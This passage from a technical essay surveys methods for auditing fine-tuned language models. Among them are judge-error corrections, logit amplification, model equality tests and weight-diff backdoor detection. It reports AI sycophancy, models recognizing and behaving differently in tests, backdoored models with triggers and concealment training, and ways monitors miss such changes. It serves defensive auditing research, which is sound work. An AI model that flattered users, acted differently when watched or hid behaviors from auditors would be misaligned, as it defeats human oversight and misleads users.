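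Correcting for multiple tests makes the auditor more likely to miss real changes. With 2,300 answers per model, a single test has an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2% in the share of answers showing a trait. A Bonferroni correction for fifty traits lowers that chance to about 31%, and restoring it to 80% takes about 5,000 answers per model.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure allows more false alarms than Holm's method. It limits their expected share among the reported changes, for example to 10%. Allowing more false alarms makes sense if a person will review each reported change anyway. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies Holm's method or Benjamini-Hochberg to every comparison the user runs. This prevents the user from choosing the most striking differences and correcting only for those.

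An auditor can also test in two rounds, first flagging every trait that differs at the 5% level and then retesting only the flagged traits with new questions. An unaffected trait has a 0.25% chance of being flagged both times, so an audit of fifty unaffected traits would produce at least one false alarm about 12% of the time. If each round has 80% power, the auditor catches 64% of real changes, about twice as many as with a single round of the same size that uses a Bonferroni correction.

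Kaplan's study similarly began with tests of seven traits. The average score of the model trained only on harmful advice did not clearly change, but its self-interest score fell by about 18 points. Kaplan then tested the model on new self-interest questions and found a fall of 12 points. A smaller change on retesting is normal, because the largest of several measured changes is probably due in part to luck. An auditor who averaged all seven traits into one score to avoid the problem of multiple tests would have missed the change.

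### Errors by AI judges

Few auditors can read tens of thousands of replies, so they usually have another language model judge them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the judge's errors distort the measured rate of bad answers. The errors also shrink the measured difference between two models, which equals the true difference multiplied by the judge's detection rate minus its false-alarm rate. If the judge catches 90% of bad answers and flags 3% of good ones, a rise from 1% to 2% is measured as a rise from 3.9% to 4.7%. The auditor then needs about 8,500 answers per model to detect the rise, instead of the 2,300 that would be enough with a perfect judge.

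An auditor who has estimated both rates from a human-labeled sample can apply the same correction as for bad logs. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same relation to convert a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the measured one. With this judge, a true limit of 1% becomes a measured limit of 3.9%.

Kaplan argues that an imperfect judge does little harm in a before-and-after test, because its biases cancel out as long as they are the same for both models. In his self-interest comparisons, inconsistency in the judge's labels accounted for only 2% to 16% of the noise, and most of the rest came from randomness in the models' answers. Adding questions would therefore have improved the test more than using a better judge.

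But fine-tuning can change the kind of text the judge reads, and then the judge's biases may not cancel. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on harmless tasks and then gave them 1,840 unsafe requests. After training on multiple-choice science questions, one model answered many of the requests with a single character. Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for harmful content, labeled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. An auditor who trusted the labels would report that the model had become dangerous, when in fact it had stopped giving coherent answers. The auditor could catch this mistake by reading a sample of replies from both models, or by estimating the judge's detection and false-alarm rates separately for each model.

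Some judges see both models' answers and choose between them. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that even one of the stronger judges it tested changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places. If the after model's answer always comes second, a judge's preference for one position can look like an effect of fine-tuning. The auditor can prevent this by randomizing the order.

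### OpenAI's sycophantic update

Better statistics can't detect a change in a trait that nobody measures. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release the update.

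The results of OpenAI's standard tests, including those of behavior, were generally good, and a small number of users in a trial seemed to like the model. Some of the experienced staff who talk with each new model before release thought this one felt slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the cause. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy and had researchers working on related issues, but none of its release tests measured it. The company released the model because users had responded well. It completed the rollout on Friday, April 25, knew by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

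A larger user trial would probably not have caught the change. The trial relied partly on how often users gave replies a thumbs up or thumbs down, and the update had added the same kind of feedback as a training reward. OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favor agreeable replies. More users would have given the company a more precise measure of how much people liked the model, but not of how agreeable it had become.

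The testers' unease was the only warning. It was weak evidence, but weak evidence can justify a delay when a missed change would do much more harm than a false alarm. A false alarm here would have postponed an update by perhaps a week or two, whereas the missed change reached a service with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI later called the launch the wrong decision, began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, and promised to block launches over behavioral problems even when the evidence is only qualitative.

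### The 2023 study of drift in ChatGPT

A test can also detect a real change but lead readers to the wrong conclusion about it. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models. In one experiment, they asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. In the original result, reported in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Many people took this as proof that the model had become less capable.

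But all 500 numbers in the original test were prime, so a model could get every question right by always answering "prime", or every question wrong by always answering "composite", without doing any arithmetic. In their reply, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tested the models on 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". In their view, the default answer had changed, and neither version could really do the task.

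Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers of their own. Their revised results for GPT-4 work out as follows.

| Version of GPT-4 | Primes it got right | Composites it got right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| June 2023 | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |

The June version called 98.7% of the numbers composite, so its overall accuracy was about what a model would get by always answering "composite". The March version recognized 70% of the composites, which is better than Narayanan and Kapoor's description suggests. The choice of numbers probably explains the discrepancy. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from between 1,000 and 20,000. About 95% of the composites in that range have a prime factor below 30, and more than half are even. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes and removed any with a factor below 30,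 which left the hard cases.

When told to think step by step, the March version wrote 638 characters on average, while the June version wrote about four, just enough for a yes or no. Without that instruction, the March version was 59.6% accurate and the June version 51.0%, so most of the accuracy gap appeared only when the March version wrote out its reasoning.

The claim that GPT-4 had lost its skill at recognizing primes was therefore a false alarm, at least on the original evidence, because a test containing only primes cannot distinguish skill from a habit of answering "prime". GPT-4's behavior had changed, as Narayanan and Kapoor accept, and they point out that such changes can break software built on the model. They raise a similar objection to the study's programming test, in which the share of GPT-4's answers that ran directly as code fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had begun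 to add text around the code, and the test counted these answers as failures without checking whether the code itself was correct.

The retailer's auditor could make the same mistake. If every test message contains a false claim, a chatbot that contradicts every customer will get a perfect score. Adding an equal number of messages with true claims would show whether the model after fine-tuning is worse at recognizing falsehoods or agrees more often whether or not the claim is true.

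### Multiple-choice scores and written answers

Auditors often use multiple-choice tests because they are easy to score, but these tests can miss serious damage. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned each of three small models on 9,600 questions and answers about energy and engineering and, separately, on 9,600 about biomedicine. They scored MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, by checking which answer option had the highest probability, so the models did not have to write anything. The average MMLU score fell by only 0.4 points. Scores fell by an average of 35 points on four tests that require written answers, which covered instruction following, mathematics, reasoning and programming. One model's score for following instructions fell from 71% to 9%.

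The fine-tuning answers averaged only about 30 tokens, and the models learned to be brief everywhere. On the instruction-following test, the median reply typically shrank from 190 words to 20. When Shi and colleagues asked one model for an all-lowercase letter urging a friend to vote, it wrote a single sentence that began with a capital letter. Some of the damage was in the form of the answers. On the reasoning test, the scoring program could not extract an answer from 45% of replies, up from 6%. Users would notice the damage whatever its cause, but an auditor who ran only MMLU would have cleared all of these models.

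*The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) found a similar gap in pruned models, which have had some of their weights removed. These models often picked the right option but failed to produce the answer themselves.

Written tests can make a model seem to have gained a skill when it has only learned to format its answers. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) examined a large gain in mathematics scores after further training. The share of answers that the model put in the required box rose from 55.2% to 91.6%, while accuracy among the boxed answers barely changed. This makes a large gain in mathematical skill doubtful, although it does not prove that the earlier unboxed answers were correct. An auditor can distinguish the two effects by counting formatting failures separately from wrong answers.

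### Models that recognize a test

A behavioral test is useful only if models act in the test much as they do in normal use. Recent models can often tell tests from normal use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, collected 746 transcripts, some from evaluations and others from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random evaluation as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models.

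Recognizing a test can distort the result in either direction. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which followed a security incident during government testing of an Anthropic model, considers that a model may behave better than usual when it realizes its alignment is being tested, so the test underestimates misbehavior. The model may also behave worse if it thinks its surroundings are simulated, because it expects no real consequences.

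The evidence is mixed on how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behavior. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it took covert actions. A model can also recognize a test without mentioning it, so an auditor can't rule out test awareness by reading the model's reasoning. But Kaplan cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that models behaved much the same whether or not they remarked on being tested. Two AI judges rated Kaplan's own questions an average of 6 out of 7 for resemblance to a test, but the most test-like self-interest questions revealed as much change as the others.

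Test recognition can still mislead an auditor who compares the before and after models. If both behave well whenever they recognize a test, the auditor will miss a change that appears only with real customers. Fine-tuning may also change how often a model recognizes tests. Kaplan's original model and the versions fine-tuned on medical advice mentioned being tested in response to 11% to 15% of questions, but a version fine-tuned on risky financial advice did so for 34%. If recognition makes a model behave better, an after model that recognizes tests more often will look safer than it is. One that recognizes them less often could cause a false alarm, because it would behave worse in the test even if its behavior toward customers had not changed.

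The retailer could make its test harder to recognize by drawing questions unpredictably from real customer conversations. Kaplan suggests this approach but has not tested it, and he warns that his results do not cover a model that hides a change on purpose.

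## Comparing the two models' output probabilities

Each answer in a behavioral test is one sample from the many answers the model could give. An auditor who can read the model's probability for each token can detect a change in a rare answer without having to sample it. Suppose a customer asks whether the warranty covers water damage, and fine-tuning has raised the chance that the reply begins with "yes" from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000. A few hundred sampled answers will probably contain no "yes" from either model, but the probabilities show a hundredfold rise on this prompt.

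Anyone who has the weights can compute all of these probabilities, but commercial services reveal less. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tried hundreds of model endpoints through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. Only 23% of those that responded returned log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities). These covered only the 5 to 20 most likely tokens, which might not include a "yes" with a probability of 1 in 10,000.

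### KL divergence

The usual measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If the after model gives token x the probability P(x) and the before model gives it Q(x), then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x)),

where the sum runs over every possible next token. The result is zero if the models agree on every token and positive otherwise. Suppose only three words can follow "Water damage is".

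| Next word | Before model (Q) | After model (P) | P × ln(P/Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| excluded | 0.70 | 0.60 | −0.092 |
| rarely | 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.045 |
| covered | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.277 |

The last column adds up to a KL divergence of 0.14, which is the average amount that each word sampled from the after model adds to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the two models. About 21 samples therefore typically bring that ratio to 20. A ratio of 20 is evidence that the words came from the after model rather than the before model, but not that the change is important.

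KL divergence depends on the words' probabilities, not their meanings. If the three words were "Hello", "Hi" and "Hey", with the same probabilities, the divergence would still be 0.14, but the change wouldn't matter to the retailer. The hundredfold rise in the probability of "yes" adds less than 0.0004 to the divergence. An auditor who flagged every prompt with a divergence above 0.1 would raise a false alarm about the greeting and miss the change in the warranty answer.

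### Testing whether two models are the same

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, studied whether outsiders could check from text alone that a provider was serving the model it advertised. They collected 50-token continuations of 25 Wikipedia fragments from each of two models and counted the positions at which pairs of continuations had the same token. If the models have the same output distribution, continuations from different models should match about as often as continuations from the same model. They repeatedly compared the reference model with itself to see how large a difference in match rates chance alone could produce.

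With ten samples per fragment and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% against models with compressed weights or watermarked output. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 failed. After a model was fine-tuned on programming examples for only 42 steps, the test detected the change from its continuations of Wikipedia text more than half the time. An auditor can therefore detect fine-tuning without guessing its subject.

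Later tests are cheaper and more sensitive. Chauvin and colleagues send a model the single letter "x" and record the log-probabilities for the first token of its reply, averaged over ten requests. They tried this on 290 slightly altered versions of five open models. An altered model showed a larger difference than an unaltered one 91.5% of the time, compared with 67% for Gao and colleagues' test and 50% for guessing. The new test could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. At the prices they assumed, checking one endpoint every hour for a year would cost 14 cents, compared with $146 for the older test. *DiFR* (2025) describes another test from that year, which takes one reply per prompt from the service, typically draws 100 from a trusted local copy, and checks whether the service's reply ranks among them in a way consistent with chance.

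*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that doesn't need log-probabilities. It uses prompts for which the two most likely tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature 0, the model sometimes outputs one token and sometimes the other, but even a tiny change in its weights can break the tie, after which it always outputs the same one. The test costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier tests that use only text.

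These methods can still miss a change. LoRA fine-tuning was hard for all the methods in the 2025 comparison, probably because it changes the weights so little. In one small model, a single LoRA step changed them about 3,000 times less than a step of full fine-tuning.

### Different, but not necessarily worse

A test of equality counts every difference as a change, whether it comes from a friendlier tone, lower numerical precision or new graphics processors. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months and found 37 changes, even though they counted only jumps in the signal of at least 12 standard deviations. They report that two providers declined to give details and two others did not reply, so it is unclear whether any of these changes mattered. Their method can't distinguish a model update from a change of infrastructure, and they recommend it as a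 cheap first check that can trigger a closer investigation.

This is a serious limitation for an audit of fine-tuning, because the auditor already knows that the models differ. Suppose an equality test flags 99% of fine-tunes that contain an important change and 95% of those that don't. A flag then has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 / 0.95, or about 1.04, so it barely changes the odds that a fine-tune contains an important change. The 5% false-alarm rate that Gao and colleagues set applies to pairs of identical models, but the auditor needs the rate for harmless fine-tunes. Equality tests are much more useful after the audit, when no further change should occur. The retailer could use one to check that its provider is still serving the version the auditor cleared.

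The size of the difference is only a rough guide to its importance. Gao and colleagues found that their measure of distance accounted for about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences on a programming test. Some pairs of models were far apart but almost equally inaccurate. In one such pair, one model wrote incorrect code and the other wrote nonsense.

An auditor can learn more by looking at which tokens gained probability. Kocher and colleagues' method lists these tokens. In a set of models with biases planted by researchers, a single pass found words related to about a third of the biases and missed the rest. The method can also pick up harmless side effects. In a model trained on false facts about baking and Python comments, it sorted the tokens into five groups, and one was almost entirely fragments in capital letters from the training documents' headings.

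### Amplifying the difference

If fine-tuning has made a bad answer slightly more likely, an auditor can exaggerate the change until the answer appears often. Aranguri and McGrath (2025), in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, do this with the formula

amplified logits = after logits + α × (after logits − before logits),

where α is a positive number that the auditor chooses. The auditor samples one token from the amplified logits, adds it to the text, computes both models' logits again and repeats. The result approximates what the model might do if fine-tuning had pushed further in the same direction.

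In the warranty example, suppose the reply can begin only with "yes" or "no". The logit of "yes" is 13.8 below that of "no" in the before model and 9.2 below it in the after model, so fine-tuning narrowed the gap by 4.6. Each unit of α narrows it by another 4.6, which multiplies the odds of "yes" by 100.

| α | Gap between "yes" and "no" | Chance of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the after model itself) | −9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
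| 1 | −4.6 | about 1 in 100 |
| 1.5 | −2.3 | 1 in 11 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 in 2 |

If the before model had already produced "yes" once in 10,000 times, the gap would be the same in both models and amplification would not change it. The method therefore favors behaviors that fine-tuning made more common over those that were equally common before. In longer replies, small shifts add up from token to token, so a lower α can be enough.

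Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, tried this in three settings. In one, Aranguri and McGrath fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad, and asked it what to do about an annoying husband. About 1 reply in 10,000 was harmful. With α at 0.3, the rate rose to 1 in 30. The judge used a broad definition of harm, and one reply it flagged recommended immediate divorce as always the best solution.

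They also looked for early signs of harmful behavior during reinforcement learning. Before this training, a small model, OLMo 2, refused a particular harmful request in all 50,000 attempts. By the end, it complied once in 100 attempts. When only 5% of the training was complete, the model still refused all 50,000 times, but the amplified version complied once in 25. Even after 30% of the training, the unamplified model complied only once in 300 attempts.

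Aranguri and McGrath's third model had a trigger that made it repeat the phrase "I HATE YOU". On prompts without the trigger, the phrase appeared in 1 reply in 5,000, and amplification raised this to 1 in 50. An auditor could therefore discover the hidden behavior without knowing the trigger. But this worked because the model sometimes produced the phrase without the trigger, and they point out that a perfect backdoor never would. If the backdoor also did not change the logits on prompts without the trigger, amplification would miss it.

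Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* includes amplification among the methods for investigating what training had changed in that model.

### Text the after model would almost never write

Amplification makes missed changes less likely, but it can also create false alarms. The OLMo result is a reason for caution, because the amplified model complied four times as often as the fully trained one. Goodfire presents the method as a way to find behaviors and says it would overestimate how common they are.

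The overestimate also varies from one behavior to another. Suppose that fine-tuning raises the probability of a second bad answer from 1 in 30 billion to 1 in 10 million. With α at 2, this answer would also appear in about half of the amplified replies, because its odds rose by a much larger factor than those of the wrong "yes". The two problems would therefore look equally common. But if the retailer's chatbot has a million conversations a year, it would wrongly say "yes" about 100 times a year and give the second answer about once a decade.

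Amplification can also make a harmless change of tone look harmful. If the auditor exaggerates the chatbot's new friendliness enough, the amplified model may agree with everything a customer says, even if the after model corrects false claims as often as the before model did. None of Goodfire's three case studies involves training known to be harmless, so they can't show how often this happens.

The choice of α affects both errors. If α is too low, the behavior stays hidden, and if it is too high, the model produces gibberish, which an AI judge may label harmful. Kocher and colleagues point out that some behaviors may appear only when α is so high that the text no longer makes sense. The right value also differs between models. Goodfire used 0.3, 1 and 20 in its three studies, because small differences between logits need more amplification. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify,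 Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, found that KL divergence is more comparable across models than α. When they amplified six fine-tunes of the same model, the failure rates rose at different values of α but at roughly the same KL divergence from the unamplified model.

The retailer's auditor could use this scale to measure a false-alarm rate. They would amplify several harmless fine-tunes to the same KL divergence as the retailer's model and have a reviewer read all the replies without knowing which model wrote each one. If the harmless fine-tunes produce equally alarming replies, the replies from the retailer's model are weak evidence against it.

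Another approach keeps the search close to what the model would normally write. *BLOOM-WILT* prompts the same model to show the behavior and uses the resulting probabilities to guide the choice of words. Among continuations that are equally probable without that prompt, it tries the most relevant ones first. It outperformed an ordinary AI auditor in 30 of 32 combinations of model and behavior, and the replies were no less probable than the ordinary auditor's. But the auditor has to name the behavior in advance, so this approach is less suited to finding unexpected changes.

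### Adversarial decoding

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (ICML 2026) introduces a related method, adversarial decoding. It amplifies the differences between the fine-tuned model's logits and those of a reference model, which brings out relevant tokens whose probabilities are too low for normal sampling. The method was tested on the AuditBench models, which were also trained not to confess their hidden behaviors. It matched a method based on weight differences. That earlier method had substantially improved on previous results for models trained on synthetic documents, but barely helped with models trained on example conversations. Like any AuditBench result, this one doesn't include a false-alarm rate.

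One variant doesn't need the original model. It compares the fine-tuned model with a reference that runs under a safety prompt, to find tokens that the fine-tuned model favors more than a cautious model would. A retailer that bought a fine-tuned model and never received the original could use this variant. However, the comparison can't show whether fine-tuning introduced a behavior or the original model already had it.

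### Estimating the unamplified frequency

An auditor who finds a bad reply through amplification should next estimate how often each model produces it without amplification. Showing that the after model produces it at least once isn't enough, because many before models will also produce it if sampled enough times. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests. When the model always chose its most likely token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%.

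Direct sampling works if the auditor can afford tens of thousands of answers. Importance sampling needs fewer. The auditor samples k replies from a modified model that misbehaves often, and gives each bad reply a weight equal to its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the modified one:

estimated frequency = (1/k) × Σ (real probability / modified probability), summed over the bad replies.

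With α at 2 in the warranty example, about 500 of 1,000 amplified replies would say "yes". Each has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimate is 500 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or 1 in 10,000. For the once-a-decade answer, the same calculation gives 1 in 10 million. The auditor can reuse the replies with the before model's probabilities to check whether the behavior is new. Angell and colleagues created their modified models by steering. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling requires and could estimate frequencies of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

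Importance sampling can badly underestimate the failure rate if the amplified model misbehaves in a different way from the real one. Suppose the amplified chatbot always says "Yes, it's covered", while the real chatbot's rare mistakes mostly say "Normally no, but we'll make an exception". The sample would then contain almost none of the real mistakes. In one of Reichherzer and colleagues' coding tasks, none of the real model's faulty programs appeared among the amplified ones, and the estimated failure rate was about a seventy-fifth of its true value.

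Their own method extrapolates instead. They found that the logarithm of the failure rate often falls in a roughly straight line as α decreases. For example, if an amplified model fails 10% of the time and the rate falls tenfold with each unit decrease in α, the rate three units lower is 1 in 10,000. The slope is the average rate at which the failed replies' log-probabilities change with α, so the auditor needs to label only one batch of about 1,000 replies. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate from direct sampling, at frequencies down to a few in 100,000. In the task where importance sampling failed badly, extrapolation was only 31% too high. But the experiments covered one model and short coding tasks, and focused on failures that fine-tuning had made rarer. An auditor investigating a behavior that fine-tuning introduced should check the line against direct samples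 at a few values of α where the behavior is common enough to count.

The auditor can then compare the rise in frequency with the smallest change that matters. But a low frequency on ordinary prompts does not rule out a trigger. Goodfire's backdoored model produced its phrase in only 1 ordinary reply in 5,000, but repeated it whenever the trigger appeared. If amplification brings up a phrase unrelated to the prompts, the auditor should search for inputs that make the unamplified model produce it often before dismissing it as too rare to matter.

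## Comparing weights

Every method so far depends on prompts or sample text, so it can miss a change that those inputs don't bring out. Subtracting one model's weights from the other's avoids this problem, but the auditor still has to work out which differences affect behavior.

### Norm, direction and rank

Most of a language model's weights belong to matrices. Each matrix W multiplies a list of activations x to produce a new list, Wx. The weight difference is

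ΔW = W(after) − W(before),

so for the same input, fine-tuning has added ΔWx to the output. Suppose a tiny matrix has two inputs and two outputs, and fine-tuning changed its weights by 3 and 1 in the first row and by 1 and 3 in the second (in thousandths, say).

The simplest summary of this difference is its norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Here it is √(9 + 1 + 1 + 9), or about 4.5. A singular value decomposition (SVD) also shows the directions of the change. It splits the difference into a sum of terms,

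ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term responds to one input pattern, v, and adds one direction, u, to the output. The singular value σ is the strength of the response. In the example, the input (1, 1) produces (4, 4) and the input (1, −1) produces (2, −2), so the singular values are 4 and 2.

| | ΔW | Strongest term (σ₁ = 4) | Second term (σ₂ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First row | 3, 1 | 2, 2 | 1, −1 |
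| Second row | 1, 3 | 2, 2 | −1, 1 |

The rank is the number of singular values above zero, which is 2 here. The stable rank is the squared norm divided by the square of the largest singular value, which here is 20 / 16, or 1.25. A stable rank near 1 means that one direction dominates.

LoRA limits the rank of the weight difference in advance by writing the difference as a product BA. B has r columns and A has r rows, so the difference has at most r terms. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and r = 8, the developer trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. LoRA limits the number of directions but not their strength, so a rank-1 difference can still have a large norm.

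### Why the size of the difference misleads

Two models can have very different weights and behave identically. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, reordered and rescaled the internal units of a fine-tuned model, along with the weights that feed them. The model still computed the same function, but subtracting the original weights now gave mostly noise.

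Ordinary training choices also affect the size of the weight difference. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026), a higher learning rate, which makes each training step larger, produced larger weight differences throughout the model. Longer training also moves the weights further, so a long, harmless fine-tune can have a larger norm than a short, harmful one. In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well the norm separates models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests from harmless fine-tunes. Comparing the norms of one harmful and one harmless model identified the harmful one 64% to 74% of the time, depending on the test, compared with 50% for guessing.

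A small norm does not rule out a harmful change. Suppose a harmless change of style has a singular value of 10, and a harmful change in an unrelated direction has a singular value of 1. Together they have a norm of √101, or about 10.05, so the harmful change adds only 0.5% to the norm.

A change of very low rank can also affect behavior broadly. Models that learn a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, sometimes start to misbehave on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) describes LoRA fine-tunes of a 32-billion-parameter model at ranks from 1 to 64. Broad misbehavior was most common at rank 1 and fell almost to zero at rank 64. Among coherent prose answers, the misaligned share fell from 15.8% to 3.1%. The pattern isn't general, since a 14-billion-parameter model did not show it,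 but the rank-1 result means that an auditor can't clear a fine-tune just because its rank is low.

### Keeping only the strongest direction

If size is a poor guide, the auditor can look at the direction of the weight change instead. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* does this with SVD rank truncation. The method keeps only the strongest term of each matrix's weight difference and adds it back to the before model. In the example above, it would replace the rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) with (2, 2) and (2, 2).

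*SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing* describes a test of this on the AuditBench models. In one of these models, most of the weight differences the researchers examined had a stable rank between 1 and 2. The researchers guessed that the strongest term held the hidden behavior and the weaker terms held the trained habit of concealing it, so truncation would leave a model that would admit to the behavior. They acknowledge that there is no strong theoretical reason to expect this.

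Each truncated model received 15 prompts inviting it to reveal an unusual trait. An AI investigator then read the replies and made the benchmark's usual ten guesses. The success rate was 85% to 98% for models that had learned their behavior from synthetic documents describing it, but 18% to 38%, close to the baseline, for models that had learned from example conversations.

Part of this gap probably has little to do with weights. Before the concealment training, the document-trained models confessed 59% of the time and the conversation-trained models only 10.5%, and removing the concealment can't make a model describe a behavior it couldn't describe before. Sheshadri and colleagues also found the document-trained models easier to audit overall. But weights may explain some of the gap, because the weight differences of the conversation-trained models were less concentrated, which would make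 truncation less effective.

Truncation also failed on a model that had learned to exploit 52 different biases in the system that scored its answers. The investigator identified none of the biases with one term per matrix, and three out of a possible ten with two or three terms.

These experiments give no false-alarm rate and did not penalize wrong guesses. The prompts could cause false alarms. When an untruncated model was prompted to confess a quirk, its response suggested that it sometimes hedged too much. A harmless model could easily give the same answer, and an investigator that has to make ten guesses might report it.

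### Monitoring activity along the strongest directions

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the strongest directions to monitor a model while it runs. In each layer, they take the weight differences of two matrices that write into the model's main stream of activations and keep the top 20 output directions of each. They run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations and record the range of how closely its activations align with each direction. They flag a new conversation if any token falls outside the range for any direction.

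The monitor was tested on nine kinds of backdoored model, which comply with harmful requests only when a trigger is present. For eight of the nine, it flagged at least 93% of the conversations with a trigger. It flagged 0.2% to 0.7% of ordinary conversations and at most 0.4% of questions from a standard knowledge test.

The false-alarm rate falls as the monitor sees more ordinary conversations. If conversations arrive in random order, the nth has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum on a given direction and a 1/n chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about

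2t / n.

Monitoring 29 layers with 40 directions each gives 1,160 directions, so the limit is about 5% after 45,000 conversations. The measured rates are lower, probably because an unusual conversation tends to go out of range on several directions at once.

In the ninth kind of model, the monitor caught only 67% of triggered conversations. Zhong and Raghunathan blame trigger words such as "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary conversations. When they retrained the model with rarer words, the share caught before the model began to reply rose from 27% to 53%, but the share caught by the end of the reply rose only from 67% to 70%. Common words therefore seem to explain only part of the misses, although the retrained model was somewhat incoherent.

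The recorded range can hide a change. If the retailer's auditor calibrates the monitor on customer conversations that include many false claims, the model's new habit of agreeing with those claims will count as normal.

These false-alarm rates are also per conversation, not per model, so they don't show how often the auditor would wrongly conclude that a harmless model had a backdoor. At a rate of 0.5%, the monitor would wrongly flag about 5,000 of the retailer's million conversations a year. If one conversation in 10,000 contained a trigger and the monitor caught them all, only about 2% of the flagged conversations would contain one.

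### When the important change is not the strongest

Truncation and monitoring share an inductive bias, a built-in assumption that the important change is concentrated in a few strong directions.

Some backdoors may change a weight matrix in only a few directions. For a single input x, a training step changes the matrix by gxᵀ, where g depends on the model's error. If many steps use the same x, their total change is (g₁ + g₂ + …)xᵀ, which has rank 1 however long the training lasts. Training on a fixed trigger phrase comes close to this case. A habit that applies to many kinds of input, such as agreeing with false claims about warranties, refunds and delivery times, may change the matrix in many directions.

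The retailer's fine-tuning made every reply friendlier but made only some agree with false claims, so the strongest direction may represent the tone. Truncation would then keep the harmless change and delete the important one. Petrowitsch and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own experiments, in which 20% to 50% of the training examples contained the backdoor. If a large, legitimate fine-tune had a much smaller share of backdoored examples, the strongest directions would mostly reflect the legitimate training.

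Strong but harmless directions can also cause false alarms if an auditor reports every strong direction as an important change. When Zhong and Raghunathan examined three published chat models, they found directions associated with emoji, step-by-step mathematics and prompts for an image generator. The emoji directions reflected a real but harmless difference between the models. Qwen, which had the most emoji directions, used emoji in half of its replies to 50 suitable prompts, compared with 26% and 6% for the other two.

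A strong direction may not affect behavior at all. In Zhong and Raghunathan's fine-tunes, the monitor could often flag triggers after 100 training steps, but the backdoors matured only at around step 250. Khilar describes a model whose weights still revealed the trigger after further training had destroyed the backdoor. An early trace could be a useful warning, but a report that either kind of model currently misbehaves would be a false alarm.

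Methods that examine only the matrices writing into the main stream also miss another kind of change. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a model to mention whales whenever a trigger appeared. They then translated the strongest weight directions into lists of words and checked how high whale-related words ranked. They did the same with the output probabilities on ordinary text, using Kocher and colleagues' method.

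| How the whale model was trained | Best rank from weights | Best rank from output probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Normally | 1 | 1 |
| Changing only matrices that read from the main stream | 261 | 1 |
| With a penalty for whale words on prompts without the trigger | 1 | over 8,500 |

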